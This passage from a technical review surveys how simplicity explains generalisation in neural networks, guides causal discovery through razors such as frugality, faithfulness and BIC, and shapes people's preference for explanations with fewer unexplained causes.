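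In practice the guarantees depend on how far researchers can compress a trained network. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) reported the first useful guarantees for networks and problems of practical size in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, but described them as far from tight. For a network that labels 90% of its training images and 70% of new ones correctly, a sharp bound would have required compressing the network to about 30 kilobytes, roughly a tenth of the size they had achieved. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) found in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* that networks trained on structured data can be compressed much further than anyone had shown before. They concluded that compression alone can explain many facts about how networks generalise.

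Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the data. They are right about the explanation, but the guarantee doesn't need this assumption. Once someone has a compressed network with a low training error, the bound holds for any source of independent cases. But it would hold just as well under a code that gave its shortest descriptions to bizarre functions, so it can't explain why real data allow short descriptions in the codes that researchers use.

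### Are real data simple?

Goldblum and colleagues tried to show that real data do have this property. They used trained networks to encode the labels, then added up the lengths of the encoded labels, the compressed network and the program needed to decode it. The total was much shorter than a plain list of the labels for two standard collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and for most of the tables of data they tried.

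Fewer than one in 10²⁹ random strings can be compressed by 100 bits. The no-free-lunch theorems average over all possible labellings, nearly all of which are incompressible. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems have little bearing on real problems.

They also tested whether a bias that suits one kind of data can suit another. They turned the rows of tables about subjects such as airline delays into small images, with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the images. These networks detect local patterns that can occur anywhere in an image, and the tables had no such patterns. The networks still predicted well, and a compression bound accounted for most of their performance.

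In another experiment, a preference for simplicity removed the need to match a model's size to the amount of data. Goldblum and colleagues fitted a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on each term that grew with the square of the term's degree. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial on small samples, and at least as well as an unpenalised high-degree one on large samples.

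But data are compressible in this sense whenever a network predicts well on a large enough data set, because good predictions save bits on every label and the network needs to be described only once. The experiments therefore rule out random labels, but they don't show that the simplest function that fits the data is usually the best. There is also a risk of circularity, because treating the success of machine learning as evidence that the world is simple is, as Sterkenburg and colleagues note, the reverse of explaining that success.

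They consider three ways to fill the gap. The first is to assume that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, for example, proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature, and accepts that this has no ultimate justification. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general assumption hard to believe, because even if the laws of physics are simple, the rule for labelling a million-pixel image "cat" might not be.

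Another possibility is that people make data simple in how they collect it. They decide what to photograph, which categories to use and how to record the results, and a machine that can try an enormous number of patterns then finds some that fit. Nobody needs to specify the patterns by hand, and image recognition programs work from raw colour values. This explanation is less convincing for internet text, since the people who wrote it were not preparing data for a machine.

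The third option is to give up the general claim and ask which assumptions hold in which domain. This option has the most evidence, but it means simplicity no longer explains success in every domain.

### What images have that tables lack

In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, Batterman and Woodward (2025) develop an explanation of this local kind for images. They start with photographs of trees, rocks and a stream that Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek took in a New Jersey state park in the 1990s. Ruderman and Bialek measured how much the brightness varied at each spatial frequency, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. The results followed a power law, so the statistical pattern looks the same at every scale. Noam Levi and Yaron Oz later found similar power laws in image collections used to train networks, including handwritten digits and manufactured objects.

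Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, except where one object ends and another begins. Functions with a low norm also change little over short distances. Batterman and Woodward think this is why a preference for low norms suits images. They add that image collections contain few pictures halfway between a cat and a dog, so most cases are easy to classify.

The random-label experiment supports the emphasis on data. A network has the same capacity and the same preference for low norms whether its labels are real or random. Its success on real labels must therefore depend partly on the labels.

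Batterman and Woodward doubt that the functions networks learn from images are simple in any ordinary sense. With a colleague, they measured how often pairs of white pixels occur at a given distance in pictures of digits, and did the same for triples. The triples distinguished digits such as sevens and fours better than the pairs did. Batterman and Woodward suspect that networks rely on relations among many pixels. If so, the functions networks compute may be quite complicated, even though training is biased towards low norms.

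Much of this evidence consists of statistical similarities between images and trained networks, which don't show what causes good predictions. But the account does imply that the same networks should do worse on data without this structure. In a table, neighbouring columns may be unrelated, and methods based on decision trees, which split the data at thresholds, often predict tabular data better than networks do. This is compatible with Goldblum and colleagues' findings, because a network can predict tabular data well and still be less accurate than a decision tree.

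### Tasks where the bias hurts

Teney's earlier work had shown that a network's simplicity bias depends heavily on its activation function. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) therefore searched for the best activation function for each task they studied, including tasks with tabular data. They described the function by about 50 points joined by straight lines, so it could take almost any shape. They trained a network with one version of the function, adjusted the points to reduce the error on held-out data, and started again with new random weights and a new split of the data. To measure a trained network's complexity, they moved in a straight line from one training example to another and added up all the rises and falls in the output.

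In image classification, the search barely improved on ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it ended with a smooth variant very similar to one that engineers already use widely. ReLU's bias therefore seems close to ideal for these tasks.

The results changed when the network had to output the number of the category instead of choosing among ten options. Suppose aeroplanes are 0, cars 1 and birds 2. A picture halfway between an aeroplane and a bird is not a car, so a smooth function from pictures to numbers is a poor choice. ReLU networks were less accurate on this version of the task, and replacing ReLU with new activation functions clearly improved accuracy. The more accurate networks also computed more complex functions, which was not the case when networks chose among the ten options.

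On 16 tables of data, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees. In a table, a small change in an input can change the answer abruptly, for example when Friday becomes Saturday. Networks with learned activation functions closed the gap, and those that learned a separate activation function for each column did even better, sometimes beating the trees. The best level of complexity varied between tables, and simple functions did well on some.

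The researchers also trained networks on arithmetic with remainders, such as adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 27. On such tasks, ReLU networks often memorise the training examples and learn to predict new cases only much later, which is known as *grokking*. Networks with a learned activation function learned to predict new cases about ten times as fast. A single activation function learned from 22 arithmetic tasks together raised their average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%.

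These results do not show that the tasks need more complexity in general. For addition with remainders, the learned functions looked like sine waves, which suit answers that repeat in cycles. On one image dataset, networks of equal complexity differed in accuracy, and Teney and colleagues accept that complexity is only one aspect of an inductive bias. Some improvement was to be expected because their method tuned the activation function to each task, while ReLU stayed fixed. But the same tuning helped little in image classification, so the large gains elsewhere probably reflect a real mismatch between ReLU and those tasks. All these networks were small, and larger modern ones may already contain components that weaken the simplicity bias.

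A bias towards simplicity can also be too strong. Mingard and colleagues warn that a much stronger bias would make complex functions hard to find even when the data require them.

### When the simple feature is the wrong one

A preference for simple functions can do more damage under *distribution shift*, when the new cases come from a different source than the training cases, than when both come from the same source. Teney and colleagues tested this with images that each combined a handwritten digit and a small photograph. In the training data, both parts predicted the label. ReLU networks relied on the digit, and they did no better than chance when only the photograph predicted the label.

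Other activation functions could make a network rely more on the photograph. But it still predicted less well from photographs than a network trained only on photographs, and with enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digit.

Nothing in the training data showed that the photograph was more reliable. In many real tasks, though, people know which feature they want a network to use. Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from land birds, and most of the waterbirds in its training photographs are in front of water. The background is a *spurious feature*: it predicts the answer in the training data but does not cause it, and may not predict it in new data. A network that relies on the water will misclassify a duck on a lawn.

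Marty and colleagues use description length to predict when a network will rely on such a feature. They treat the network as an ideal compressor, which spends L bits on describing a rule and then an average of ℓ bits on each of N labels. A rule based on a more complex feature has a larger L but may have a smaller ℓ. Two rules have the same total length when L₁ + Nℓ₁ = L₂ + Nℓ₂, so the compressor switches from the shorter rule to the longer one at

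N = (L₂ − L₁) / (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂).

This is the number of extra bits needed to describe the longer rule, divided by the number of bits it saves per example.

Suppose that for the birds, a rule based on the background takes 100 bits to describe, and each label then takes 0.5 bits to encode. A rule based on the bird's body takes 700 bits and leaves 0.3 bits per label. The second rule needs 600 more bits but saves 0.2 per example, so the compressor switches to it at 3,000 examples. A third rule also infers each photograph's location from small details and uses what is typical of that place. It takes 4,700 bits and leaves 0.25 per label. It needs 4,000 more bits than the second rule and saves 0.05 per example, so the compressor switches to it at 80,000 examples. The table gives the total bits for each rule, with the lowest total in each row in bold.

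| Photographs | Background | Body | Body and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **600** | 1,000 | 4,950 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | **3,700** | 7,200 |
| 200,000 | 100,100 | 60,700 | **54,700** |

Between 3,000 and 80,000 examples, the compressor uses only the bird's body, which is the causal feature, so its predictions should still work in a new place. With fewer examples, an overly simple rule misleads it. With more than 80,000, its predictions for the places it was trained on keep improving, but they come to depend on local details that may mislead it elsewhere. With that much data, a stronger preference for simplicity would keep it from relying on those details.

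Such a range does not always exist. If recognising the place took 100 extra bits instead of 4,000, the compressor would switch directly from the background to the third rule at 2,800 examples, without ever relying on the body alone. The range also depends on how the photographs were chosen. If the collection included more ducks on lawns, the background would be less reliable, and the compressor would stop using it after fewer examples.

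### Shape, colour and watermark

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues altered Colored MNIST, a benchmark that uses colour as a misleading clue to handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was below 5. Each image could contain three clues:

- The shape of the digit determined the label, apart from any noise the researchers added.
- The colour depended on the label and on which of two environments the image came from. In one environment low digits were green and high digits red, and in the other the colours were reversed.
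- A watermark in the last column of pixels identified the environment, but only for a network that had memorised which patterns belonged to which environment.

In the first scenario there was no watermark, and three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour predicted the label correctly 75% of the time and shape always did. The best rule based on colour leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, while a perfect rule based on shape leaves none. The theory implies that a network should start with colour and switch to shape once it has enough examples for the bits saved on labels to exceed the extra bits needed to describe the shape rule.

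In the second scenario, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels and coloured the digits to match the flipped labels, so shape predicted the label only 85% of the time. Colour and watermark together always predicted it, but a network had to memorise 100 watermark patterns to use them. The theory implies that a network should rely on shape for a while and then switch to the watermark.

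The researchers used prequential coding to estimate the description length of each rule. For each clue, they trained networks on growing sets of images in which only that clue was informative. They then added up the extra bits needed before the networks' predictions stopped improving. By this measure, a clue is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

They then trained networks on images with all the clues of each scenario and scrambled one clue at a time to see how far accuracy fell. In both scenarios, the networks switched main clues at close to the predicted number of examples. The researchers repeated the comparison with more or less reliable clues and different numbers of watermarks. The networks stopped relying on colour sooner when it was less reliable, and relied on shape for longer when there were more watermarks to memorise. Across these settings, the predicted and observed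 switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

The match is close partly because the researchers measured simplicity with the same kind of network whose behaviour they wanted to predict. The experiment shows that you can predict which clue a network will use when it has a choice from how reliable each clue is and how quickly the network learns each one separately. It doesn't show that networks prefer short descriptions in a code unrelated to networks.

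The theory also compares rules that use entirely separate features, so it predicts a sudden switch from one to another. The real networks switched gradually, probably because a network can start to use shape while still partly using colour. Most real tasks have many interacting features that each predict part of the answer, and there may be no single main one. The networks in the experiment had only two hidden layers and the images were tiny, because each estimate of description length required many training runs.

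Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data could sometimes keep a network on the causal feature, and that pretraining on varied data helps because a network that already recognises birds needs fewer extra bits to use them. But pretraining could also reduce the extra bits needed to recognise places, which would make the second switch happen with less data. To choose the right amount of data, an engineer would need to know where the switches occur and which feature is causal. The compressor can't provide this information, because the total it minimises depends only on how long each rule is and how well it predicts, not on whether the feature it uses causes the label.

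## How does simplicity help to infer causes from data?

Methods for inferring causes from observations rely mainly on which variables are independent of each other, not just on how well one variable predicts another. They still need a preference for simplicity, because many causal graphs are compatible with the same independencies.

### From arrows to independencies

Rain makes roads wet, and wet roads make cars skid. If rain affects skidding only by wetting the road, cars skid equally often on roads that are wet from rain and on roads that someone has just washed. Rain and skidding are then independent *given* the state of the road. The general rule, called the *causal Markov condition*, is that once we know the values of a variable's direct causes, the variable is independent of everything it does not affect, directly or indirectly. Researchers usually assume that the graph has no loops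 and leaves out no common cause of its variables.

Rain → wet road → skid implies this independence, but so do the reversed chain, skid → wet road → rain, and a fork in which the wet road causes both the rain and the skid. These three graphs are *Markov equivalent*, meaning that they imply exactly the same independencies, so no test of independence can distinguish them.

A graph behaves differently when two arrows meet at the same variable. In *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014) give the example of a car that won't start because of an empty battery or a broken starter. Across all cars, the two faults are presumably independent. But for a mechanic who sees only cars that won't start, a charged battery makes a broken starter much more likely. So the graph battery → car starts ← starter implies that the two causes are independent,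 but not that they are independent given the effect. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl showed that two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet at a third. By this rule, the 25 loop-free graphs on three variables form 11 equivalence classes.

Adding an arrow never makes a graph violate the Markov condition. A *complete* graph, with an arrow between every pair of variables, implies no independencies, so it is compatible with any data. The mechanic's records would also fit a graph with an added arrow from batteries to starters, so the mechanic needs some version of Occam's razor to reach a specific conclusion.

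### Which graphs count as simplest?

Researchers have proposed several versions. Each one starts with the graphs that satisfy the Markov condition and excludes some of them.

| Condition | Graphs it excludes |
|---|---|
| Minimality (Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines) | Graphs that could lose an arrow and still satisfy the Markov condition |
| Minimality (Pearl) | Graphs for which some rival implies all the same independencies and at least one more |
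| Frugality | Graphs with more arrows than the sparsest one that satisfies the Markov condition |
| Faithfulness | Graphs that fail to imply some independence that holds in the data |

Each condition excludes every graph that the conditions above it exclude, and sometimes more. Faithfulness can exclude every graph. *The Frugal Inference of Causal Relations*, by Forster, Raskutti and colleagues, describes a bell that rings if and only if two fair coins land the same way up. Any two of the three variables (the two coins and the bell) are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. Nine graphs satisfy the Markov condition here. None is faithful, because any graph that implies all three pairwise independencies also wrongly implies that the third variable is independent of the other two together. Frugality keeps the three graphs with only two arrows, including the true one.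 It can't choose among them, because the observations look the same whichever variable we treat as the effect.

Forster and colleagues defend frugality because it favors testable hypotheses. They show that each arrow missing from a graph corresponds to one basic independence, and that all the other independencies the graph implies follow from these. The graph with the fewest arrows therefore implies the most claims that data could refute. In Baker's terms, this supports a methodological razor rather than an epistemic one, since being easy to refute doesn't make a graph more likely to be true. *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption* (2018) similarly says that Pearl's minimality need not be a metaphysical principle about what the causal world is like.

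### Paying for each arrow

With real data, we have to estimate independencies from a finite sample, in which even independent variables will be slightly associated by chance. *Constraint-based* methods run a statistical test for each independence. The widely used PC algorithm starts with a link between every two variables and deletes a link as soon as it finds that the two seem independent given some other variables. *Score-based* methods score each graph by its fit to the data minus a penalty for its complexity, and look for the graph with the best score.

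A common score is the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC), which the statistician Gideon Schwarz published in 1978. Expressed as a description length, it charges

(k/2) log₂ N bits

for a graph with k adjustable numbers and N observations. Suppose A, B and C are yes-or-no variables, and A and B independently cause C. The true graph needs one probability for A, one for B, and four for C, one for each combination of its causes. That makes six. The complete graph adds an arrow from A to B, so B needs two probabilities, one for each value of A, and the total is seven. At 1,000 observations, the extra parameter costs ½ log₂ 1000, or about five bits.

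The complete graph will fit slightly better because it can use any chance association between A and B. If A and B are independent, the saving averages 0.7 bits and exceeds five bits less than 1% of the time, so the BIC will almost always leave the arrow out. If B instead has a probability of 55% when A is present and 45% when it is absent, the arrow saves about eight bits on average, and the BIC will usually keep it.

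The BIC can also leave out a real arrow. If the two probabilities are 52% and 48%, the arrow saves only about two bits at 1,000 observations, which is usually too few for the BIC to include it. At 10,000 observations, the arrow saves about 12 bits and the penalty is 6.6 bits, so the BIC will usually include it.

Scoring every graph is possible for three variables but not for ten, because ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ loop-free graphs. David Chickering's *greedy equivalence search* therefore makes one small change at a time and keeps the changes that improve the score. Each change is quick to score because the BIC is a sum with one term for each variable, so adding an arrow into C changes only C's term.

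*Learning directed acyclic graphs based on sparsest permutations* (Raskutti and Uhler, 2013) presents an algorithm that applies frugality by searching through orderings of the variables. For each ordering, it draws an arrow from an earlier variable to a later one unless the two are independent given all the other variables that precede the later one. With the order A, B, C, it draws no arrow from A to B, because they are independent, but draws arrows from both to C. With the order A, C, B, it needs all three arrows, because A and B are dependent given C. After trying every ordering, the algorithm keeps the graphs with the fewest arrows.

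Raskutti and Uhler proved that, given the true independencies, this method finds the right equivalence class if and only if the graphs in that class have fewer arrows than every other graph that satisfies the Markov condition. *Causal Razors* (2023) calls this requirement u-frugality, to distinguish it from ordinary frugality, which allows ties. U-frugality is strictly weaker than faithfulness.

Forster and colleagues give an example where the difference matters. Suppose intelligence helps people win a Nobel Prize and also leads them to schools that teach networking, which helps them win too. Among laureates, someone with less of one advantage probably has more of the other, which lowers the association between intelligence and choice of school. If this exactly cancels the direct influence of intelligence on choice of school, the two are independent given the prize. A constraint-based method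 that finds this independence will delete the real arrow between them. Frugality recovers the true graph, which has four arrows, because all graphs outside its equivalence class need at least five.

In simulations with up to eight variables, the sparsest-permutation algorithm found the correct links more often than several standard methods, including PC and greedy equivalence search. But it searches through every ordering of the variables, and there are 40,320 orderings for eight variables and about 479 million for 12. *Choosing DAG Models Using Markov and Minimal Edge Count* (2024) therefore uses frugality to check graphs that faster algorithms propose, rejecting any with more arrows than another graph that also satisfies the Markov condition.

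### When two effects cancel

Suppose a heater has an outdoor sensor and runs harder on cold days. Let A be how cold it is outside, B the heater's output and C the temperature of the room. In suitable units,

B = 2A + N₁

C = 3B − 6A + N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are independent random disturbances with a variance of 1. Cold weather cools the room directly but also warms it through the heater. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

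C = 3(2A + N₁) − 6A + N₂ = 3N₁ + N₂.

The weather (A) cancels out, so the temperature of the room (C) is independent of it. The true graph has three arrows, A → B, A → C and B → C, where B is the heater's output. But the graph A → B ← C, in which the weather and the room's temperature both cause the heater's output, has only two. It implies only that A and C are independent, so it fits the data exactly. If A and the disturbances follow bell curves, B = 2A + 0.3C plus a small disturbance describes the heater's output well.

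Frugality therefore selects the wrong graph. So do faithfulness and the BIC, which penalizes the wrong graph for one fewer parameter. More data of the same kind won't help, because the wrong graph fits as well as the true one however many days we observe. But the two graphs imply different results for interventions.

| Intervention | True graph | Two-arrow graph |
|---|---|---|
| Raise A by 1 | B rises by 2, C stays the same | B rises by 2, C stays the same |
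| Raise B by 1 | C rises by 3 | C stays the same |
| Raise C by 1 | B stays the same | B rises by 0.3 |

The two-arrow graph wrongly implies that turning up the heater doesn't warm the room. Anyone who takes control of the heater and tries a few settings will see that it does. They will also see the room get colder on cold days, because the heater no longer compensates for the weather.

Minimality in the sense of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines does not exclude the true graph, since deleting any of its three arrows would imply an independence that doesn't hold. Getting to the sparser two-arrow graph requires reversing an arrow as well as deleting one. This kind of minimality is safe partly because it excludes so little. Raskutti and Uhler show that every ordering of the variables yields at least one graph that satisfies it.

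Philosophers usually discuss a medical case that Germund Hesslow published in 1976. Contraceptive pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes thrombosis. If the two effects cancel exactly, the sparsest graph has thrombosis causing pregnancy. Forster and colleagues call this an undetectable failure, because a false graph accounts for every independence in the data. Measuring another variable can make the failure detectable. Suppose pregnancy causes thrombosis by raising the level of some chemical in the blood. With the chemical included, no graph is faithful, and two graphs tie for sparsest with four arrows each. One of the two is the true graph.

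Knowing the order of the variables solves the problem more directly. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, point out that we then only need to test whether each possible arrow is zero. Suppose we know that the weather can affect the heater and the room, and the heater can affect the room, but none of these effects can run in reverse. We can then compare days with the same heater output. If the room is colder on the days when it is colder outside, the arrow from the weather (A) to the room (C) must be there.

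### How often do effects cancel?

The usual defence of faithfulness is that the three coefficients have zero probability of cancelling exactly if they are set independently and can take any value in a continuous range.

However, a near miss can look the same in a finite sample. If the −6 in the heater example were −5.9, the correlation between A and C would be about 0.03. The BIC would usually select the wrong graph with 1,000 observations, and would need about 9,000 for an even chance of selecting the right one. Uhler and colleagues studied such near misses for coefficients spread evenly between −1 and 1, and found that the problem gets worse as graphs grow larger and denser. For three variables with all three arrows, a calculation on the same assumption shows that the BIC would treat A and C as independent about one time in ten at 1,000 observations. Near misses can be common even with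 ten variables that have about two neighbours each, which implies fundamental limits for the PC algorithm.

In regulated systems, even exact cancellation doesn't have to be a coincidence. An engineer who knows that each unit of heat warms the room by 3 and each unit of cold cools it by 6 will set the sensor's coefficient to 2 to keep the temperature steady. With different insulation, the engineer would choose a different coefficient. The probability argument assumes that no coefficient depends on the others, so it doesn't apply here. The philosopher Holly Andersen argued in 2013 that we should expect violations of faithfulness in systems that evolved or were designed to stay in equilibrium. Animals regulate their temperature and blood sugar, so a physiologist has more reason than a geologist to distrust the sparsest graph.

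### Which of two variables is the cause?

With only two variables, counting arrows doesn't help to find the causal direction, because X → Y and Y → X have one arrow each. The two graphs are also Markov equivalent, and *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) notes that nobody can tell them apart without interventions or additional assumptions.

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, proposed such an assumption. They measure the complexity of the distributions themselves and assume that the distribution of the cause carries no information about the mechanism that produces the effect, so knowing P(cause) doesn't allow a shorter description of P(effect | cause).

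Suppose X is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and Y is X² plus either 0 or 1, depending on a coin toss.

| X | Possible values of Y |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 4 or 5 |
| 3 | 9 or 10 |

We learn nothing about squares or coins from knowing that the four values of X are equally common. In the other direction, describing P(Y) and P(X | Y) separately repeats some information, because Y = 1 is both twice as common as any other value of Y and the only one that leaves X uncertain.

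If X causes Y and the assumption holds, then, up to a constant number of bits,

K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X)) ≤ K(P(Y)) + K(P(X | Y)).

Either pair of descriptions is enough to reconstruct the joint distribution of X and Y, so neither total can be shorter than the shortest description of that distribution. When the cause and the mechanism share no information, the total length of their descriptions equals this minimum. The two descriptions must be separate because, as *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) explains, the totals in both directions would be equal if we could use the shortest description of one part to help describe the other.

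The inequality allows ties, and nobody can compute K, so researchers use substitutes. One is to require *additive noise*, where the effect is a function of the cause plus a disturbance that is independent of the cause. In the example, the disturbance is 0 or 1 whatever X is. No such rule works from Y to X, because X is uncertain only when Y is 1. But if the function is a straight line and both the cause and the disturbance follow bell curves, additive noise fits equally well in both directions. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) used an additive-noise test on 98 real pairs of variables and found that the undecided pairs tended to be close to linear. When forced to choose a direction for every pair, one version of the test was right 66.3% of the time and another 54.1%.

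Another substitute is description length. These methods add up the bits needed for the supposed cause, for a curve that predicts the effect, and for the errors around the curve, then choose the causal direction with the smaller total. Some count (k/2) log₂ N bits for the curve, as the BIC does. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2026), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL*, found that existing methods barely use the description length of the supposed cause. On a scale where guessing scores 50, comparing only the description lengths of the two possible causes scored between 49 and 56 for four methods. Their method, RDMDL, instead counts the bits needed to record the cause at about the resolution that a good histogram would use.

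### Tests on real pairs

The standard test is a collection of real cause-effect pairs that Mooij and colleagues assembled in Tübingen. The 2014 version had 100 pairs from 37 data sets, such as the altitude and temperature of weather stations. Additive noise, one of the best methods overall, was right for 63% of them, plus or minus ten points. Mooij and colleagues concluded that some methods can distinguish cause from effect, but statistically significant results would need more data.

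*One Ruler* (Stienstra, June 2026), a preliminary paper, compared several methods under the same rules, including the description-length method SLOPE and an ordinary file compressor. The compressor method sorts the data points by X and compresses the list of steps from each Y to the next, then does the same with X and Y swapped. If Y depends smoothly on X, the steps in Y are small and compress well. *FoundCause* (June 2026) tested a pretrained model on 102 pairs.

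| Method | Accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | 63% | Mooij and colleagues |
| Additive noise | 60.4% | Brogueira and Figueiredo |
| SLOPE | 73.3% | Brogueira and Figueiredo |
| SLOPE | 77.2% | Stienstra |
| RDMDL | 71.9% | Brogueira and Figueiredo |
| File compressor | 74.7% | Stienstra |
| Pretrained model | 68.4% | *FoundCause* |

These studies differ in which pairs they include and how they count them. The pretrained model got 76.5% of the pairs right, but only 68.4% when pairs from the same source counted for less. SLOPE's published accuracy was 82.4%, which Stienstra attributes to leaving out pairs for which the method gave no answer. The collection is also small. Stienstra's 95% confidence interval for the compressor runs from 63% to 85%, which covers every figure in the table except those for additive noise.

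Most of these methods do better than guessing, but that doesn't show that they succeed for the reason Janzing and Schölkopf gave. In the benchmark, causes take only a few distinct values more often than effects do, so a method could do well by using how people rounded the numbers. Brogueira and Figueiredo checked for this by testing RDMDL on pairs with many distinct values, and it did about as well as before. They also expected that when one part of the description length pointed in the wrong direction, the other would point more strongly in the right one, but this did not appear to happen.

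Stienstra's compressor failed a more direct test. When Y depends on X without noise and the relationship is reversible, the theory predicts no difference between the directions, so the method should be right about half the time. It was right 27.6% of the time on average, and the result depended heavily on the shape of the curve. Stienstra attributes this to the way the method rounds values before compressing them. This doesn't overturn the 74.7% accuracy on real pairs, but part of that accuracy comes from the shapes of the distributions rather than from measuring causal asymmetry.

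The methods can also give an answer when neither direction is right. Countries with more storks have more human births, and Mooij and colleagues suggest that land area explains both. A method that must choose a direction will still return storks or births as the cause. In a simulation of 500 direct and 500 confounded pairs, Stienstra found that the difference between the compressor's two directions was typically about six times as large when one variable caused the other as when the pair was confounded. A small difference could therefore signal confounding. SLOPE's confidence scores gave no such signal.

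## When do people prefer simpler causal explanations?

Engineers design causal discovery algorithms to favour graphs with few arrows. Psychologists have found that people also often favour explanations with fewer causes. They have measured how strong this preference is, which causes people count when judging simplicity, and when the preference disappears or reverses.

### One disease or two?

A preference for simplicity is hard to test because simpler explanations are often more probable too. In 1993 Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall asked people why a woman felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. People rated pregnancy above the combination of mononucleosis, a lack of exercise and a virus. But Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, points out that the combination was also less probable by the participants' own estimates, so they may have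 rated pregnancy higher without considering simplicity.

Lombrozo therefore used invented diseases. Students read that Treda, an alien on the planet Zorg, has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, while Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels and a Humel infection only the spots. When students had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose Tritchet's syndrome as the most satisfying explanation. Many of them said that one disease was more likely than two, which is true if all three are equally common.

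In her next experiment, Lombrozo told 144 participants how many of Zorg's 750 aliens had each disease. Tritchet's syndrome always affected 50, but the numbers for the other two diseases varied. In one version they were 268 and 280. If these two diseases are independent, about 100 aliens have both, so the two-disease explanation is twice as probable as Tritchet's syndrome. The table shows the share of participants who would choose the single disease if people chose explanations in proportion to their probability, alongside the share given by the curve Lombrozo fitted to the actual choices.

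| Probability of two diseases compared with one | Choosing one disease, in proportion to probability | Choosing one disease, fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| One fifteenth | 94% | 97% |
| Equal | 50% | 79% |
| Twice | 33% | 68% |
| Three times | 25% | 61% |
| Ten times | 9% | 37% |

On this curve, the two-disease explanation has to be about five times as probable as the one-disease explanation before half the participants choose it. If participants gave the stated numbers their full weight, which is consistent with the data, the figure is about four. Lombrozo describes this as a prior that favours the simpler explanation by about 4 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 6.

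Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the preference for one disease. Most participants (69%) correctly solved a separate problem about the probability of two events together, and they were not significantly more likely than the others to choose two diseases. In the most extreme version, however, each of the two diseases affected more than four in five aliens, and people's habits in diagnosing real illnesses may not apply when diseases are that common.

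The preference also depends on how people receive the probabilities. In 1994 David Lagnado directly told 20 computer science students the probability that a patient had both diseases, and most chose whichever explanation was more probable. But each student saw the same problem with several different probabilities, which made the purpose of the study easy to guess. In her final experiment, Lombrozo also found that people could overcome the preference when the information clearly favoured the complex explanation.

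Choosing a simple explanation can also change what people remember. In another of Lombrozo's experiments, 108 participants saw test results for individual aliens instead of totals. People who chose a simple but unlikely explanation tended to overestimate how common the disease it involved had been. If this also happens outside the laboratory, a doctor's memory of past cases could make the next simple diagnosis look better supported than it is.

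### Which causes do people count?

In these experiments, the explanation with fewer causes also had fewer unexplained causes. Pacer and Lombrozo, in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, separated the number of causes from the number of unexplained causes. Suppose insomnia explains why someone is tired and a poor appetite explains why they have lost weight. If depression caused both, the explanation has three causes instead of two, but only the depression is unexplained.

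Pacer and Lombrozo told each participant about one of two sets of fictional alien diseases. In the first set, a chain, Hummel's disease can cause Tritchet's disease, which causes the symptoms. In the second, a diamond, Hummel's can cause both Tritchet's and Morad's, which together cause the symptoms. Tritchet's and Morad's can each also arise without Hummel's. Participants chose between two explanations of an alien's symptoms, one that included Hummel's disease and one in which the alien did not have it.

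| | Causes with Hummel's (unexplained) | Causes without Hummel's (unexplained) | Chose the explanation with Hummel's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 (1) | 1 (1) | 44% |
| Diamond | 3 (1) | 2 (2) | 83% |

People had no clear preference about including Hummel's disease in the chain, where both explanations have one unexplained cause. They did include it in the diamond, where doing so leaves one unexplained cause instead of two. If they wanted as few causes as possible, they would have left it out in both cases. The experiment was small, since only 36 of the 68 people recruited passed the comprehension checks.

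A second experiment, with 291 people who passed, also showed participants how often the diseases occurred. They saw 120 aliens in groups of ten, for 3.5 seconds each, with coloured boxes marking each alien's diseases. Depending on the version, the sample favoured one explanation or the other by up to 3 to 1. In the chain, people chose roughly in proportion to these frequencies. In the diamond, they chose as if they had initially given the explanation with one unexplained cause a 69% probability, or odds of about 2.2 to 1.

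Few people mentioned simplicity when they justified their choices (11% in the first experiment and 8% in the second). In a later experiment, Pacer and Lombrozo found that the preference was stronger when the unexplained cause was strongly linked to its effects. They suggest that such a cause is a compact way to store and communicate information that helps people predict and intervene.

### When people prefer more causes

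Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues reported in 2017 that people can prefer the more complex explanation, and in 2023 they concluded that causal mechanisms strengthen this preference. In much of this research, people judge explanations in ordinary language, so they may consider what makes a good answer as well as what is true.

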